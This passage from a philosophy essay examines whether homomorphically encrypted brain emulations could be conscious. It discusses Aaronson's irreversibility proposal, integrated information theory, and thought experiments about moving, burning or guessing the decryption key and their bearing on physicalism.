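If "use" has to mean guiding action in the outside world, whether an emulation passes depends on what the operator has connected to it. An encrypted emulation with a decryption chip at its loudspeaker would pass, while an unencrypted emulation in a sealed box would fail. To exclude every encrypted emulation, the theorist would have to require the key at each internal step. An interest in representation for its own sake gives no reason to add that requirement, and it would also exclude the dentist, since her nerves use the key only on incoming and outgoing signals.

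### What a gate forgets

Encrypted gates keep traces of inputs that plain gates would erase. A theorist who cares about causal structure can appeal to this difference, which has nothing to do with decoding, and could propose that a mind needs gates that erase such traces.

This condition accepts both plain machines and rejects the encrypted one. But real neurons don't completely discard the effects of extra signals. When strong signals make a neuron fire, a weak extra signal can still make it fire slightly earlier or later, and the difference in timing affects other cells. In this respect the brain is somewhat like the encrypted circuit. A theorist could say that these traces are harmless in brains because they are small, or because they have a function of their own. But it isn't obvious why a trace that never affects the decrypted result should count against consciousness in a computer.

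### Aaronson's arrow of time

In the 2014 talk in which he described Drucker's puzzle, Aaronson also suggested a solution. A conscious system, he proposed, has to take part in the arrow of time, the difference between past and future that we see when an egg breaks and never reassembles. To do so, it must continually pick up microscopic fluctuations and irreversibly amplify them into stable, large-scale records that others could copy. The underlying process is decoherence, in which so much information about a quantum system spreads into its surroundings that the system's possible states no longer interfere with one another.

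Aaronson proposes amplification as a necessary condition for consciousness, not a sufficient one, and doesn't claim that the brain is a quantum computer. Amplification alone would be a very weak condition, since a Geiger counter turns the decay of a single atom into an audible click. The proposal therefore also requires that a conscious system have no "clean digital abstraction layer". A system has such a layer if an outsider could obtain, without destroying the system, a description that predicts its behavior extremely well and treats any quantum effects as ordinary random noise. Geiger counters have one, and so do computers, even those with a quantum random number generator. Whether brains have one is an open question. If nanobots could someday copy a brain and predict its owner's behavior, apart from a few differences due to chance, Aaronson would take this as evidence that brains have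 such a layer.

If they don't, several puzzles go away. Nobody could make an exact copy of you, so you needn't wonder whether to let someone send a scan of your brain to Mars and destroy the original. You also wouldn't have to worry about being a Boltzmann brain, a brain with false memories that forms by chance in empty space and disappears a moment later, because such a brain wouldn't last long enough to leave permanent records. Aaronson admits he has no convincing argument for the proposal apart from the number of puzzles it solves.

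Aaronson says that the homomorphically encrypted brain "might no longer work", because the fluctuations it amplifies would be "in the clear" and so would leak information. Suppose that whether an emulated neuron fires depends on the path of one electron in the hardware. The hardware can encrypt a record of the path only after the electron has taken it, and by then the chip and its surroundings have already registered the event in readable form. Shielding the emulation from all such events would prevent the leak, but then the emulation wouldn't amplify any of them and would fail the condition.

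A plain emulation fails for a more basic reason. Engineers design digital chips so that stray electrons make no difference, which gives every ordinary computer a clean digital layer. Aaronson accepts that two of the older puzzles, the giant lookup table and the people passing slips of paper, would not produce consciousness unless someone built them in a way that removed this layer. The same should hold for the plain program and the plain circuit.

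A theorist who wants to accept the plain computer but reject the encrypted one could drop the part about the digital layer and require only irreversible amplification. Ordinary computers pass this weaker test because they constantly erase information and give off heat. But the encrypted circuit passes too, since it runs on the same kind of chip and gives off more heat because it does far more work. Neither version of the test separates the two machines, since the full version rejects both.

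The full version has other problems. A commenter, wolfgang, asked whether a quantum computer that does nothing irreversible until one photon escapes into space would be made conscious by that photon. Aaronson replied that he never meant the condition to be sufficient, and that one photon carries away too little information to matter. Another objection is that in some possible universes every process eventually reverses itself, so nothing in them would count as irreversible. Aaronson speculates that ours is different because records of what we do escape at the speed of light to where nobody can retrieve them. If that turned out to be false, we should conclude that the proposal had failed, not that nobody had ever been conscious.

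The view also seems to permit torturing a machine that begs for mercy. Aaronson answers that if nothing about the machine is irreversible, its owner can restore it from a backup, or even run the torture in reverse. This answer works better for killing than for pain, because a backup can give an emulated person their future back but doesn't show that the torture never hurt.

### Views that reject most digital computers

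Some well-known theories reject the encrypted emulation only because they reject nearly all digital minds. Campero and colleagues classify objections to digital consciousness by whether they apply to a system's inputs and outputs, its algorithm, or its physical makeup, and grade their force in three degrees. At degree 1, consciousness depends on something besides computation, but digital consciousness is still possible. At degree 2, digital consciousness faces serious practical obstacles, and at degree 3 it is impossible. Picky quasi-functionalism usually belongs at degree 1, because it has to allow that ordinary digital computers could be conscious.

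Campero and colleagues place integrated information theory at degree 3, the level of physical makeup. The theory uses a quantity called Φ (phi) to measure how far the parts of a system jointly determine its past and future states in a way that no division into separate parts could reproduce. Systems that behave identically can have very different values of Φ. Campero and colleagues reproduce an example with three tiny networks, each of which counts eight inputs and then gives an output. All three go through the same sequence of overall states. Two are unified systems, one with a richer structure than the other, but the third splits into two smaller systems and has a Φ of zero as a whole.

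Chalmers has asked why an ordinary computer can't be conscious on this theory, since the program it runs may have a highly unified structure. Φ stays low however abstractly we describe the machine, because everything the program does passes through underlying components such as a serial processor. On this theory, then, none of our three test machines would be conscious if run on an ordinary computer.

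Custom chips might have a higher Φ if they have enough feedback. A network in which signals travel only forward has a Φ of zero, but an emulator feeds each new brain state back in. When the encrypted chip multiplies, most digits of the product depend on many digits of both factors, which could make the chip harder to split into independent parts than the plain one. If so, integrated information theory might give the encrypted chip a higher Φ. But any experience the chip had would depend on its physical wiring and needn't resemble that of the person it was emulating.

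Biological views are less exact about which systems could be conscious. Searle's appeal to the causal powers of brains excludes any computer that has only the right program. Seth is more cautious. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, he doubts that AI is or could be conscious but doesn't rule out a conscious artifact, which he says might have to be closer to a living system than conventional digital computers are. Campero and colleagues put Seth and Cao at degree 2. They report Seth's view that the need to keep a body alive affects every level of biology, so mind and material can't be cleanly separated the way software and hardware can.

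They link this to Geoffrey Hinton's idea of mortal computation, in which what a system has learned depends so closely on its particular hardware that it is lost when that hardware fails. Johannes Kleiner, whom Shiller cites on the difficulty of separating hardware from software, has argued that consciousness is mortal computation. Brain emulations are not mortal in this sense, because an operator can pause one, copy it to another computer and restart it, whether or not it is encrypted.

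*On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* agrees that biological naturalism counts against AI consciousness but denies that every noncomputational form of functionalism has to. A picky theorist, who accepts digital computers but rejects encrypted computation, needs the second claim to be true.

### Verdicts on the three machines

In the table, "accepts" means only that a condition doesn't exclude the machine. The machine may still lack something else necessary for consciousness. The machines run on ordinary computers unless the table lists a custom chip.

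| View or condition | Plain program | Plain circuit | Encrypted circuit | Reason independent of encryption? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations vary with the person's thoughts | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Yes |
| Fast enough to keep up with the surroundings | Depends on speed | Depends on speed | Depends on speed | Yes |
| Causal integration and continuity | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Yes |
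| Order | Accepts, if loose | Accepts, if loose | Rejects | Partly |
| Enbrainment | Rejects | Accepts on a custom chip | Accepts on a custom chip | Yes |
| States with an identity of their own | Rejects, if strict | Accepts on a custom chip | Rejects, if strict | Yes |
| States that later parts can use | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Yes |
| Key at work in every step | Accepts, since there is no key | Accepts, since there is no key | Rejects | No |
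| Gates that forget | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Doubtful |
| Irreversible amplification alone | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Yes |
| Aaronson's full proposal | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Yes |
| Integrated information theory | Rejects | Rejects, but a custom chip might pass | Rejects, but a custom chip might pass | Yes |
| Biological views | Reject or doubt | Reject or doubt | Reject or doubt | Yes |

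## Testing each answer by moving and destroying the key

In her eighth and ninth steps, Taylor moves the key, destroys it, and asks whether anything has happened to the emulated person. A theory of encrypted minds now has to settle whether the key itself matters, which it could leave open while the key lay on the desk.

These steps are aimed at someone who accepts an encrypted mind when the key is at hand but not in Drucker's case, where the key is in another galaxy. They are not aimed at the picky theorist, who has already rejected the encrypted emulation, but they are still a useful test of picky theories because some of those theories depend on where the key is.

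### A centimeter at a time

Suppose the encrypted emulation is conscious while the key is beside it. Taylor assumes that moving the key one centimeter away makes no difference, and that moving it another centimeter makes no difference either. After about 10¹⁸ such moves, the key is a light-year away, and the emulated person should still be conscious. She stops at a light-year so that somebody could still, in principle, fetch the key.

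The argument so far is a heap argument, so it is open to the objection that many tiny differences can add up to a large one. Taylor also has an argument that uses only one journey. A courier takes the key a light-year away, the computer finishes its run, and the courier brings the key back. The operator then decrypts papers, jokes and complaints about the workload. If nobody was conscious during the run, the courier's trip removed a mind without changing anything in the computer or the results. That is hard to believe for someone who agrees that somebody would have been conscious during the same run if the key had stayed nearby.

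One way to resist is to accept a sudden jump. At some distance, say forty meters, moving the key one centimeter farther ends the emulated person's experience, and moving the key back restores it. The person never reports a gap, because the computer goes through the same states wherever the key is. The alternative is that the experience fades a little with each centimeter. The person then keeps describing a vivid red while seeing less and less of it, like Chalmers's Joe, although nobody has replaced any part of the machine.

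A better version of the fading view could draw on *Quantity of experience* (Bostrom 2006), which argues that two brains in identical states have two experiences, not one. Bostrom thinks a computation that runs on unreliable parts, or partly in parallel, could in a sense produce a fractional number of identical experiences. A fading theorist could say that when the key is half a light-year away, there is half as much of the emulated person's experience but it feels the same, so the person is right about the red. But Bostrom's fractions depend on how the computer's parts work, and moving the key doesn't change that.

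Both views have odd practical consequences. A nurse could relieve an encrypted patient's pain by carrying the key down the corridor, but the patient would go on groaning and would later remember a night of agony, even though they had felt only part of it or none of it.

### Burning the key

In step 9, somebody burns the key while it is a light-year away from the computer. Taylor argues from locality that the emulated person survives. If the fire changed what the computer did, anyone checking the computer's arithmetic could learn of the fire a year before its light arrived, which physics doesn't allow. So the fire could change only the person's experience, leaving the computer exactly as it was. She thinks accepting such a change is about as problematic as believing in philosophical zombies, which are physically just like us but feel nothing.

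Relativity makes the dependence stranger, because observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events are simultaneous. A technician sitting beside the computer and a passenger flying overhead toward the key would disagree by about 26 seconds about what the computer was doing when the key burned. If the key burned in the Andromeda galaxy, they would disagree by about two years. So if burning a distant key ends consciousness, there seems to be no fact about which thought was the last conscious one. Aaronson raised a similar problem about people who email their brains to Mars and want the copy running "before" the original dies.

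A theorist could answer that the mind ends when light from the fire reaches the computer. This answer gives a definite moment, but if the computer is in a sealed vault, the light changes nothing inside the vault.

Some properties depend on distant events without any signal. A woman becomes a widow when her husband dies, however far away he is. Beliefs, which are the main subject of Taylor's argument, may be partly like this. Putnam argued in the 1970s that two people in the same internal state can mean different things by "water" if the liquid around them is different. But those people have drunk and washed in the liquid, whereas the emulated person may never have had anything to do with the key. And whether somebody is in pain doesn't seem to depend on the contents of a distant safe. Taylor grants that mental states could depend on the whole physical universe but not on any one region, which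 would still satisfy natural supervenience. Her locality argument therefore makes dependence on the key implausible but not incoherent.

After the fire, the machine still holds the evaluation key, which it needs to keep noise down. A commenter in a 2014 forum thread, *[LINK] Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, points out that if a simulation could run indefinitely without public key material of this kind, each of the 2ᴺ possible keys of *N* bits might decrypt the same run into a different valid history, so one run would produce 2ᴺ simulations. Because the evaluation key normally fits only one secret key, one reading is still the correct one even after the secret key is destroyed.

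Another commenter in the thread tells a story about two office workers, Bob and Debra, who each wear the key to an encrypted emulation. The emulations have the same design, and each is spending five minutes working out whether it is conscious. Bob and Debra unplug their keys and go to the bathroom for four minutes. When Debra plugs hers back in, her emulation needs one more minute and then produces a new and convincing proof that it is conscious. Bob's key got wet and no longer works, so he can read only gibberish and plans to shut his emulation down. Debra objects that Bob's accident can't have made his emulation lose consciousness. They agree that it has lost only the ability to prove that it is conscious. Debra's emulation asks her to waterproof her key so that nobody can use a broken one as an excuse to shut it down.

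Nobody has such a proof, and a strict theorist would deny that either emulation was conscious. But the story works well against someone who accepts that Debra's emulation is conscious but denies that Bob's is. It also shows why the answer could matter, since Bob is about to switch off something that may be a person.

### Guessing the key

Suppose someone later finds the destroyed key by luck or brute force. Taylor asks whether consciousness stopped when the key was destroyed and resumes when the key is found. She admits that searching for a key is real computational work, but it doesn't resemble the work of running a brain, so it is a poor candidate for what produces the experience.

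Someone could reproduce the key by luck, with hardly any work. If the operator's software made the key from a random 128-bit number, a child who tossed a coin 128 times and wrote down the results could, by an extremely unlikely coincidence, produce that number. If an encrypted mind exists only while a copy of its key does, the emulated person would become conscious when the child recorded the last toss, even though nobody knew that the number was the key. A theorist could require that somebody recognize it as the key, but then the emulated person's experience would depend on what someone else knows.

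Resch (2017) asked on a mailing list what would happen if someone destroyed the key before the run began. Bruno Marchal answered that nothing would change from the encrypted person's point of view, except that they would be unlikely to reach the people outside. Marchal would still refuse an encrypted upload, because he might not arrive where he meant to go, not because he feared dying. He would also refuse ordinary teleportation if he learned that the company had lost the key to the box at the other end. His worry is a good reason to care about the key, and it doesn't require believing that the key produces consciousness.

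### Does the key matter?

A commenter on Aaronson's 2022 post imagines a ritual that generates a key and provably destroys it, and asks whether the mere existence of a short key that nobody can ever find is enough to distinguish an encrypted mind from a waterfall. If a theory requires only that a fast decoding map exist mathematically, the answer is yes, because a map with the key's value built into it exists even after every copy of the key is destroyed. If the theory requires a physical copy of the key, the answer becomes no when the last copy is destroyed.

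The table shows what different requirements imply, assuming that the encrypted emulation would otherwise be conscious.

| What the theory requires | Key a light-year away | Last copy burned during the run | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the key within a certain distance | Not conscious | Not conscious | Carrying the key out of the room can end a pain |
| A copy anywhere in the universe | Conscious | Not conscious after the fire | A distant fire ends a mind at no definite moment |
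| Somebody eventually decrypts the run | Depends on the future | Not conscious, unless somebody guesses the key | Pain today depends on what a courier does next year |
| A copy existed when the run began | Conscious | Conscious | Two computers in the same state can differ because of their pasts |
| A fast decoding map exists mathematically | Conscious | Conscious | The theory accepts encrypted minds |
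| States that are not in encrypted form | Not conscious | Not conscious | The theory rejects encrypted minds even with the key on the desk |

Several of the readability rules depend on a physical copy of the key. Tomasik's weights rise when the key is on a disk beside the computer, and Kosoy's sketch may give a different answer when the key is on paper nearby. Conditions on the machine's workings, such as whether its gates erase information, belong in the last row and give the same answer wherever the key is.

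A picky theorist who doesn't want minds to depend on distant objects therefore has to say that the encrypted emulation isn't conscious even when the key is present, as picky quasi-functionalism already does. So Taylor's steps 8 and 9 undermine the halfway position, on which encrypted minds are conscious only while the key is within reach, but they don't refute picky quasi-functionalism.

They also show how somebody might become picky. Many people find it hard to believe that a computer processing what looks like noise is conscious when nobody in the galaxy can read it. If the key makes no difference, this doubt applies equally to the computer on the desk. But anyone confident that the computer on the desk is conscious can reason the other way and conclude that the one in Drucker's case is too. Locality implies that either both computers are conscious or neither is, but it doesn't settle which.

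### One mind in two machines

Locality is harder to apply when no single machine contains the whole computation. The Ethereum Foundation's *Secret Sharing DAOs* (2014) describes a network in which no computer stores a full copy of the system's state. Instead, each computer stores shares, which are points on curves. To share a number among five computers so that any three can recover it, we can encode the number in a parabola and give each computer a different point on it. It takes three points to determine the parabola.

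With two machines, bits are simpler. We split each bit into two shares, as on masked chips, but keep the shares in different places. XOR works as it does on those chips. To compute *a* AND *b*, the machines need to communicate, and they need some random bits from a helper, who deals out shares of *x*, *y* and *z* in advance, where *z* is *x* AND *y*. The machines then do the following:

1. Each sends the other its share of *a* ⊕ *x* and its share of *b* ⊕ *y*. Both machines now know these two bits, which we can call *d* and *e*.
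2. Each takes its share of *z* and XORs it with *d* times its share of *y* and *e* times its share of *x*.
3. Machine 1 also XORs in *de*.

This works because *a* is *d* ⊕ *x* and *b* is *e* ⊕ *y*, so multiplying them gives *de* ⊕ *dy* ⊕ *ex* ⊕ *xy*. Here is 1 AND 1:

| Bit | Share in machine 1 | Share in machine 2 | XOR of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *b* | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *x* | 1 | 0 | 1 |
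| *y* | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *z* | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *d* | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *e* | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Result | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Everything that either machine holds or receives looks random, including *d* and *e*, because neither machine has *x* or *y*. Two machines could run a whole brain emulation this way, and somebody who examined only one of them could not find out what the emulated person was thinking, even with unlimited computing power. In an encrypted computer, by contrast, the ciphertexts and evaluation key together determine the hidden bits, so somebody with enough computing power could find them.

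If there is a mind here, it belongs to the pair of machines. Suppose we record everything machine 2 sends, switch it off, and run machine 1 again with the recording. Machine 1 goes through exactly the same states as before, but those states are now compatible with any thought the emulated person might have had. It is hard to see how the person could still be there. So whether machine 1 is part of a mind can depend on what another machine is doing, perhaps a light-year away.

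A commenter on Taylor's post describes a quantum version with two entangled computers. Each shows only random noise, and only someone who brings them together can read their joint computation. Whether one of them is currently part of a mind might then depend on whether someone has already looked at the other. The commenter doesn't know whether anyone could build such computers. Taylor replies that non-locality seems essential to the computation itself in this case.

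Her reply suggests how to state the locality premise. A mind may depend on distant things only if they take part in the computation. Destroying machine 2 stops the emulation at the next AND, as soon as an expected message fails to arrive, but the encrypted emulation carries on as before if somebody burns the key.

An operator can also make the computation causally depend on the key while it runs. Instead of bootstrapping, the computer could send each noisy ciphertext to a keyholder, who decrypts it, re-encrypts it and sends it back. Someone who thinks the key must be in use for the emulated person to be conscious might accept this arrangement and reject the usual one. On that view, whether the person is conscious would depend on how the computer removes noise, even though the gates between those steps work identically.

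The split machines cause a different problem for a picky theorist who accepts masked chips. Moving the two shares apart one centimeter at a time raises the same questions about jumps and fading as moving the key did. If distance doesn't matter, the theorist has to accept a mind spread over a light-year, in which every AND takes at least a year and neither half contains any information about what the person is thinking. Yet the theorist would still reject an encrypted mind that fits in one box. These positions are consistent, but a theorist who rejects encrypted minds because their memory looks like noise can't defend holding both.

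### Alice reads her mail

If an encrypted mind can survive the loss of its key, it can know things that nobody else can find out. The clearest example is Gottesman's scenario, which began as a reply to the physicist Leonard Susskind. Susskind had imagined an observer called Alice entering a simulated black hole to see the answer to a problem that might be too hard for any quantum computer. This seemed to threaten the quantum extended Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a quantum computer can efficiently simulate everything in nature. Aaronson reports that Gottesman replaced the black hole with encryption. In Gottesman's version, Alice lacks the key to her encrypted emails, so she encrypts an upload of herself to read them.

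If the encrypted Alice is conscious, she learns what the emails say but has no efficient way to tell anyone outside. In the black-hole version, Alice could return if somebody ran the whole simulation in reverse, but she would forget the answer on the way.

Gottesman denies that any of this violates the thesis. In a comment under Aaronson's post, he writes that the difficulty lies in decrypting information about the message, not in learning it. Learning the information normally means decrypting it, but here it can be learned without being decrypted. He adds that cryptographers quite often discover that a definition of security doesn't mean what they thought it did. Susskind agrees that the thesis holds if it is formulated correctly.

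Aaronson imagines Alice shopping for a laptop to explain why he sees this as a question about her rather than about physics. She might not care what was inside the laptop, even a black hole, as long as it gave her the answers, but she would care if normal use killed her or trapped her in a simulated world that she could leave only by forgetting what she had learned. He also argues that the person who asked the question has to see the answer. If any agent would do, we could put every possible answer into a quantum superposition, create an agent who looks only where the answer happens to be right, and declare any such problem solved. So whether the problem counts as solved depends on whether the encrypted Alice is still Alice.

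A commenter called Zeb could imagine moving into an ordinary simulation one neuron at a time, but thought an encrypted neuron could not communicate with the rest of the brain. Aaronson suggested keeping the decryption key during the replacement and throwing it away afterward. Zeb pointed out that anyone with the key could read the emails. That is true of emails that have already arrived, but others may arrive after Alice has thrown the key away. Aaronson's suggestion joins two arguments. Encrypting an emulation gate by gate requires the key at every stage, and the key is then removed in Taylor's steps 8 and 9.

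### What physics can't quickly reveal

In step 10, Taylor concludes that an encrypted mind knows things that nobody could efficiently work out from a complete description of the present physical world. It knows what it is experiencing, and perhaps also the answer to a hard puzzle or the key.

An operator can show the encrypted person the key without much difficulty. In the simplest schemes, the evaluation key contains the secret key encrypted under itself. The operator can feed those ciphertexts into the emulated person's encrypted visual input, without knowing the key, and the person will see it on a screen. Several commenters on Aaronson's post wondered whether somebody inside could then signal to us, for instance by varying the timing of the computation. Aaronson answered that the encryption would be insecure if they could. The ciphertexts look random whatever the person does, so the person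 can't tell us the key.

A complete description of the physical world may still include a key that has been burned. The laws of quantum physics are reversible, and a commenter under Taylor's post points out that information about the key may survive in smoke and radiation. An observer who knew the state of everything might run the laws backward, recover the key, and decrypt the mind fairly quickly. Taylor replies that the key can burn very far away, where its heat might fall into a black hole. In any case, she doesn't think a mind can depend directly on such distant traces. Likewise, she argues that we have access to the past only through its effects on the present, so an encrypted person's beliefs shouldn't depend on a key that existed long ago.

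She supports this by imagining a computer whose encrypted state came about by chance, so that no key ever existed. Another commenter objected that this was absurdly unlikely. Taylor agreed that this part of the argument is somewhat suspect, but kept the principle that only the present and the recent past matter. Step 10 therefore depends on locality, as step 9 does.

### Three ways to pay

Taylor states the consequences using three functions that describe natural supervenience. *f* maps each state of reality to its physical state, *g* maps it to its mental state, and *h* maps the physical state to the mental state. If reality is nothing but physics, *g* and *h* are effectively the same function.

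If there are encrypted minds without keys, the physical state still determines the mental state, but no quantum computer can efficiently compute *h*, which maps the first to the second. Taylor then asks whether *g* is any easier to compute. It could be if reality contains more information than physics describes, or if reality runs on something more powerful than a quantum computer, as it would if a stronger computer were simulating our universe.

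| Path | Can a quantum computer compute *g* efficiently? | Can reality itself? | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | Minds outrun reality |
| B | No | Yes | Reality computes more than physics |
| C | Yes | Yes | Reality contains more information than physics |

On path A, even someone who knew everything about reality could not efficiently work out what the encrypted person experiences. The experience would be like a mathematical fact that is hard to compute, but someone would be having it. Taylor finds this unsatisfactory because an extra computation seems to be producing the experience, and there is nowhere for that computation to happen.

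She illustrates path B with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells whose simple rules allow it to contain computers. Creatures in the grid might rely on RSA encryption, but we could break it with a large quantum computer, because our universe allows more powerful computation than theirs. Something may likewise have more computing power than our universe allows. Path B raises the question of why we find ourselves in a universe limited to quantum computing.

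On path C, facts about large-scale patterns, including minds, are part of reality alongside the particles. Taylor compares this loosely to HashLife, a method of running the Game of Life that tracks high-level features as well as individual cells.

Taylor finds path A the least intuitive and thinks path B has the fewest conceptual problems. Her main view is that either B or C is true, which would make strict physicalism false, but she considers it dogmatic to be confident in either one.

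### Objections to the three paths

The rainbow objection also bears on readability. It holds that something can be hard to reconstruct from particles and still be entirely physical. The commenter who raised it calls it a category error to use efficient reconstruction as a test of whether physics determines something. The commenter adds that if rainbows fail the test too, we should conclude that appearances in general exceed physics, not just minds.

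Taylor doubts that rainbows fail, but she accepts the generalization, since appearances are mental anyway. She doesn't count every hard-to-compute fact as an addition to physics. For example, if no program can compute the digits of some number, and *n* is the number of atoms in a table, then the table determines the number's *n*th digit, but nobody can work it out. This doesn't threaten physics, because nobody observes the digit either. An encrypted person, however, does observe their own beliefs, and Taylor thinks a fact that is observable but impossible to compute efficiently suggests that something is missing from physics.

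J Bostock prefers path A and asks why encryption should hide anything from an omniscient observer, since it only maps one set of states onto another. If the observer can find the right high-level description of an ordinary computer, perhaps they can find one for the encrypted computer too. Taylor answers that encryption makes finding the right description intractable.

Others accept path A without alarm. One commenter asks why polynomial time should matter so much, and another says that an omniscient observer with limited computing power will naturally miss anything that takes a hard computation to find. Taylor relies on her view that some fairly efficient process must produce our experiences. When a critic points out that some real things cannot be computed efficiently, she agrees, but says that beliefs are different because somebody has access to them.

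I find the defenders of path A more convincing because only an outsider needs to do the hard calculation. The computer running the encrypted Alice produces her thoughts efficiently, and encryption doesn't help her solve hard puzzles any faster than an unencrypted Alice could. A commenter similarly argues that brains have their own computing power and don't seem to need any more to make their experiences real.

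The commenter who suggested that an observer could encrypt herself and examine the mind from the inside thinks this gets around the problem. To observe several minds under different keys, the observer would add a layer of encryption for each. Taylor replies that this observer is no longer using only what physics makes readable, so minds still go beyond physics in Taylor's sense. The commenter later doubted that someone with only the evaluation key would always have the public key, and conceded that the three-way choice might stand. Even if the plan works, the observer learns the answer as Alice does and can't report it to anyone outside.

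### Is this a reason to be picky?

A theorist could avoid all three paths by denying that encrypted computers have minds, but the problem arises only when the key is missing. With the key on the desk, a complete physical description includes the key, and decryption is easy. To deny that the computer has a mind even then, the theorist also has to rely on locality. The argument is that a mind without a key would have an unacceptable consequence, and the key makes no difference to whether there is a mind, so there was no mind even with the key. This is a valid argument for a picky theory. A theorist who shared the worry could instead give up digital minds altogether, or bet that no encryption is secure against everything physics allows.

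Even if we deny that the encrypted mind exists, some facts remain hidden. Adele Lopez suggests replacing the person with a simulated robot that senses its surroundings and draws simple conclusions. An encrypted tax calculation raises the same problem. If the total is $412 and the key is gone, nobody can efficiently find that figure in the physical state of the computer. Taylor agrees that facts about encrypted computations in general go beyond physics in her sense. She focuses on minds because their existence is harder to deny, whereas someone might say that the tax total isn't really there.

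A picky theorist can also deny that the total exists while the key is missing, but this is awkward. If someone found the key, the operator could decrypt the total in a moment, and it would be odd to say that finding the key had brought the total into existence. If the theorist accepts that the total was there all along, then the physical world already contains facts that nobody can efficiently read from it, and the theorist needs a reason why thoughts can't be among them.

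The most promising reason is that experience is special, so what someone feels must be efficiently readable from physics even if a tax total need not be. But this is the readability rule again, and human brains may not meet it.
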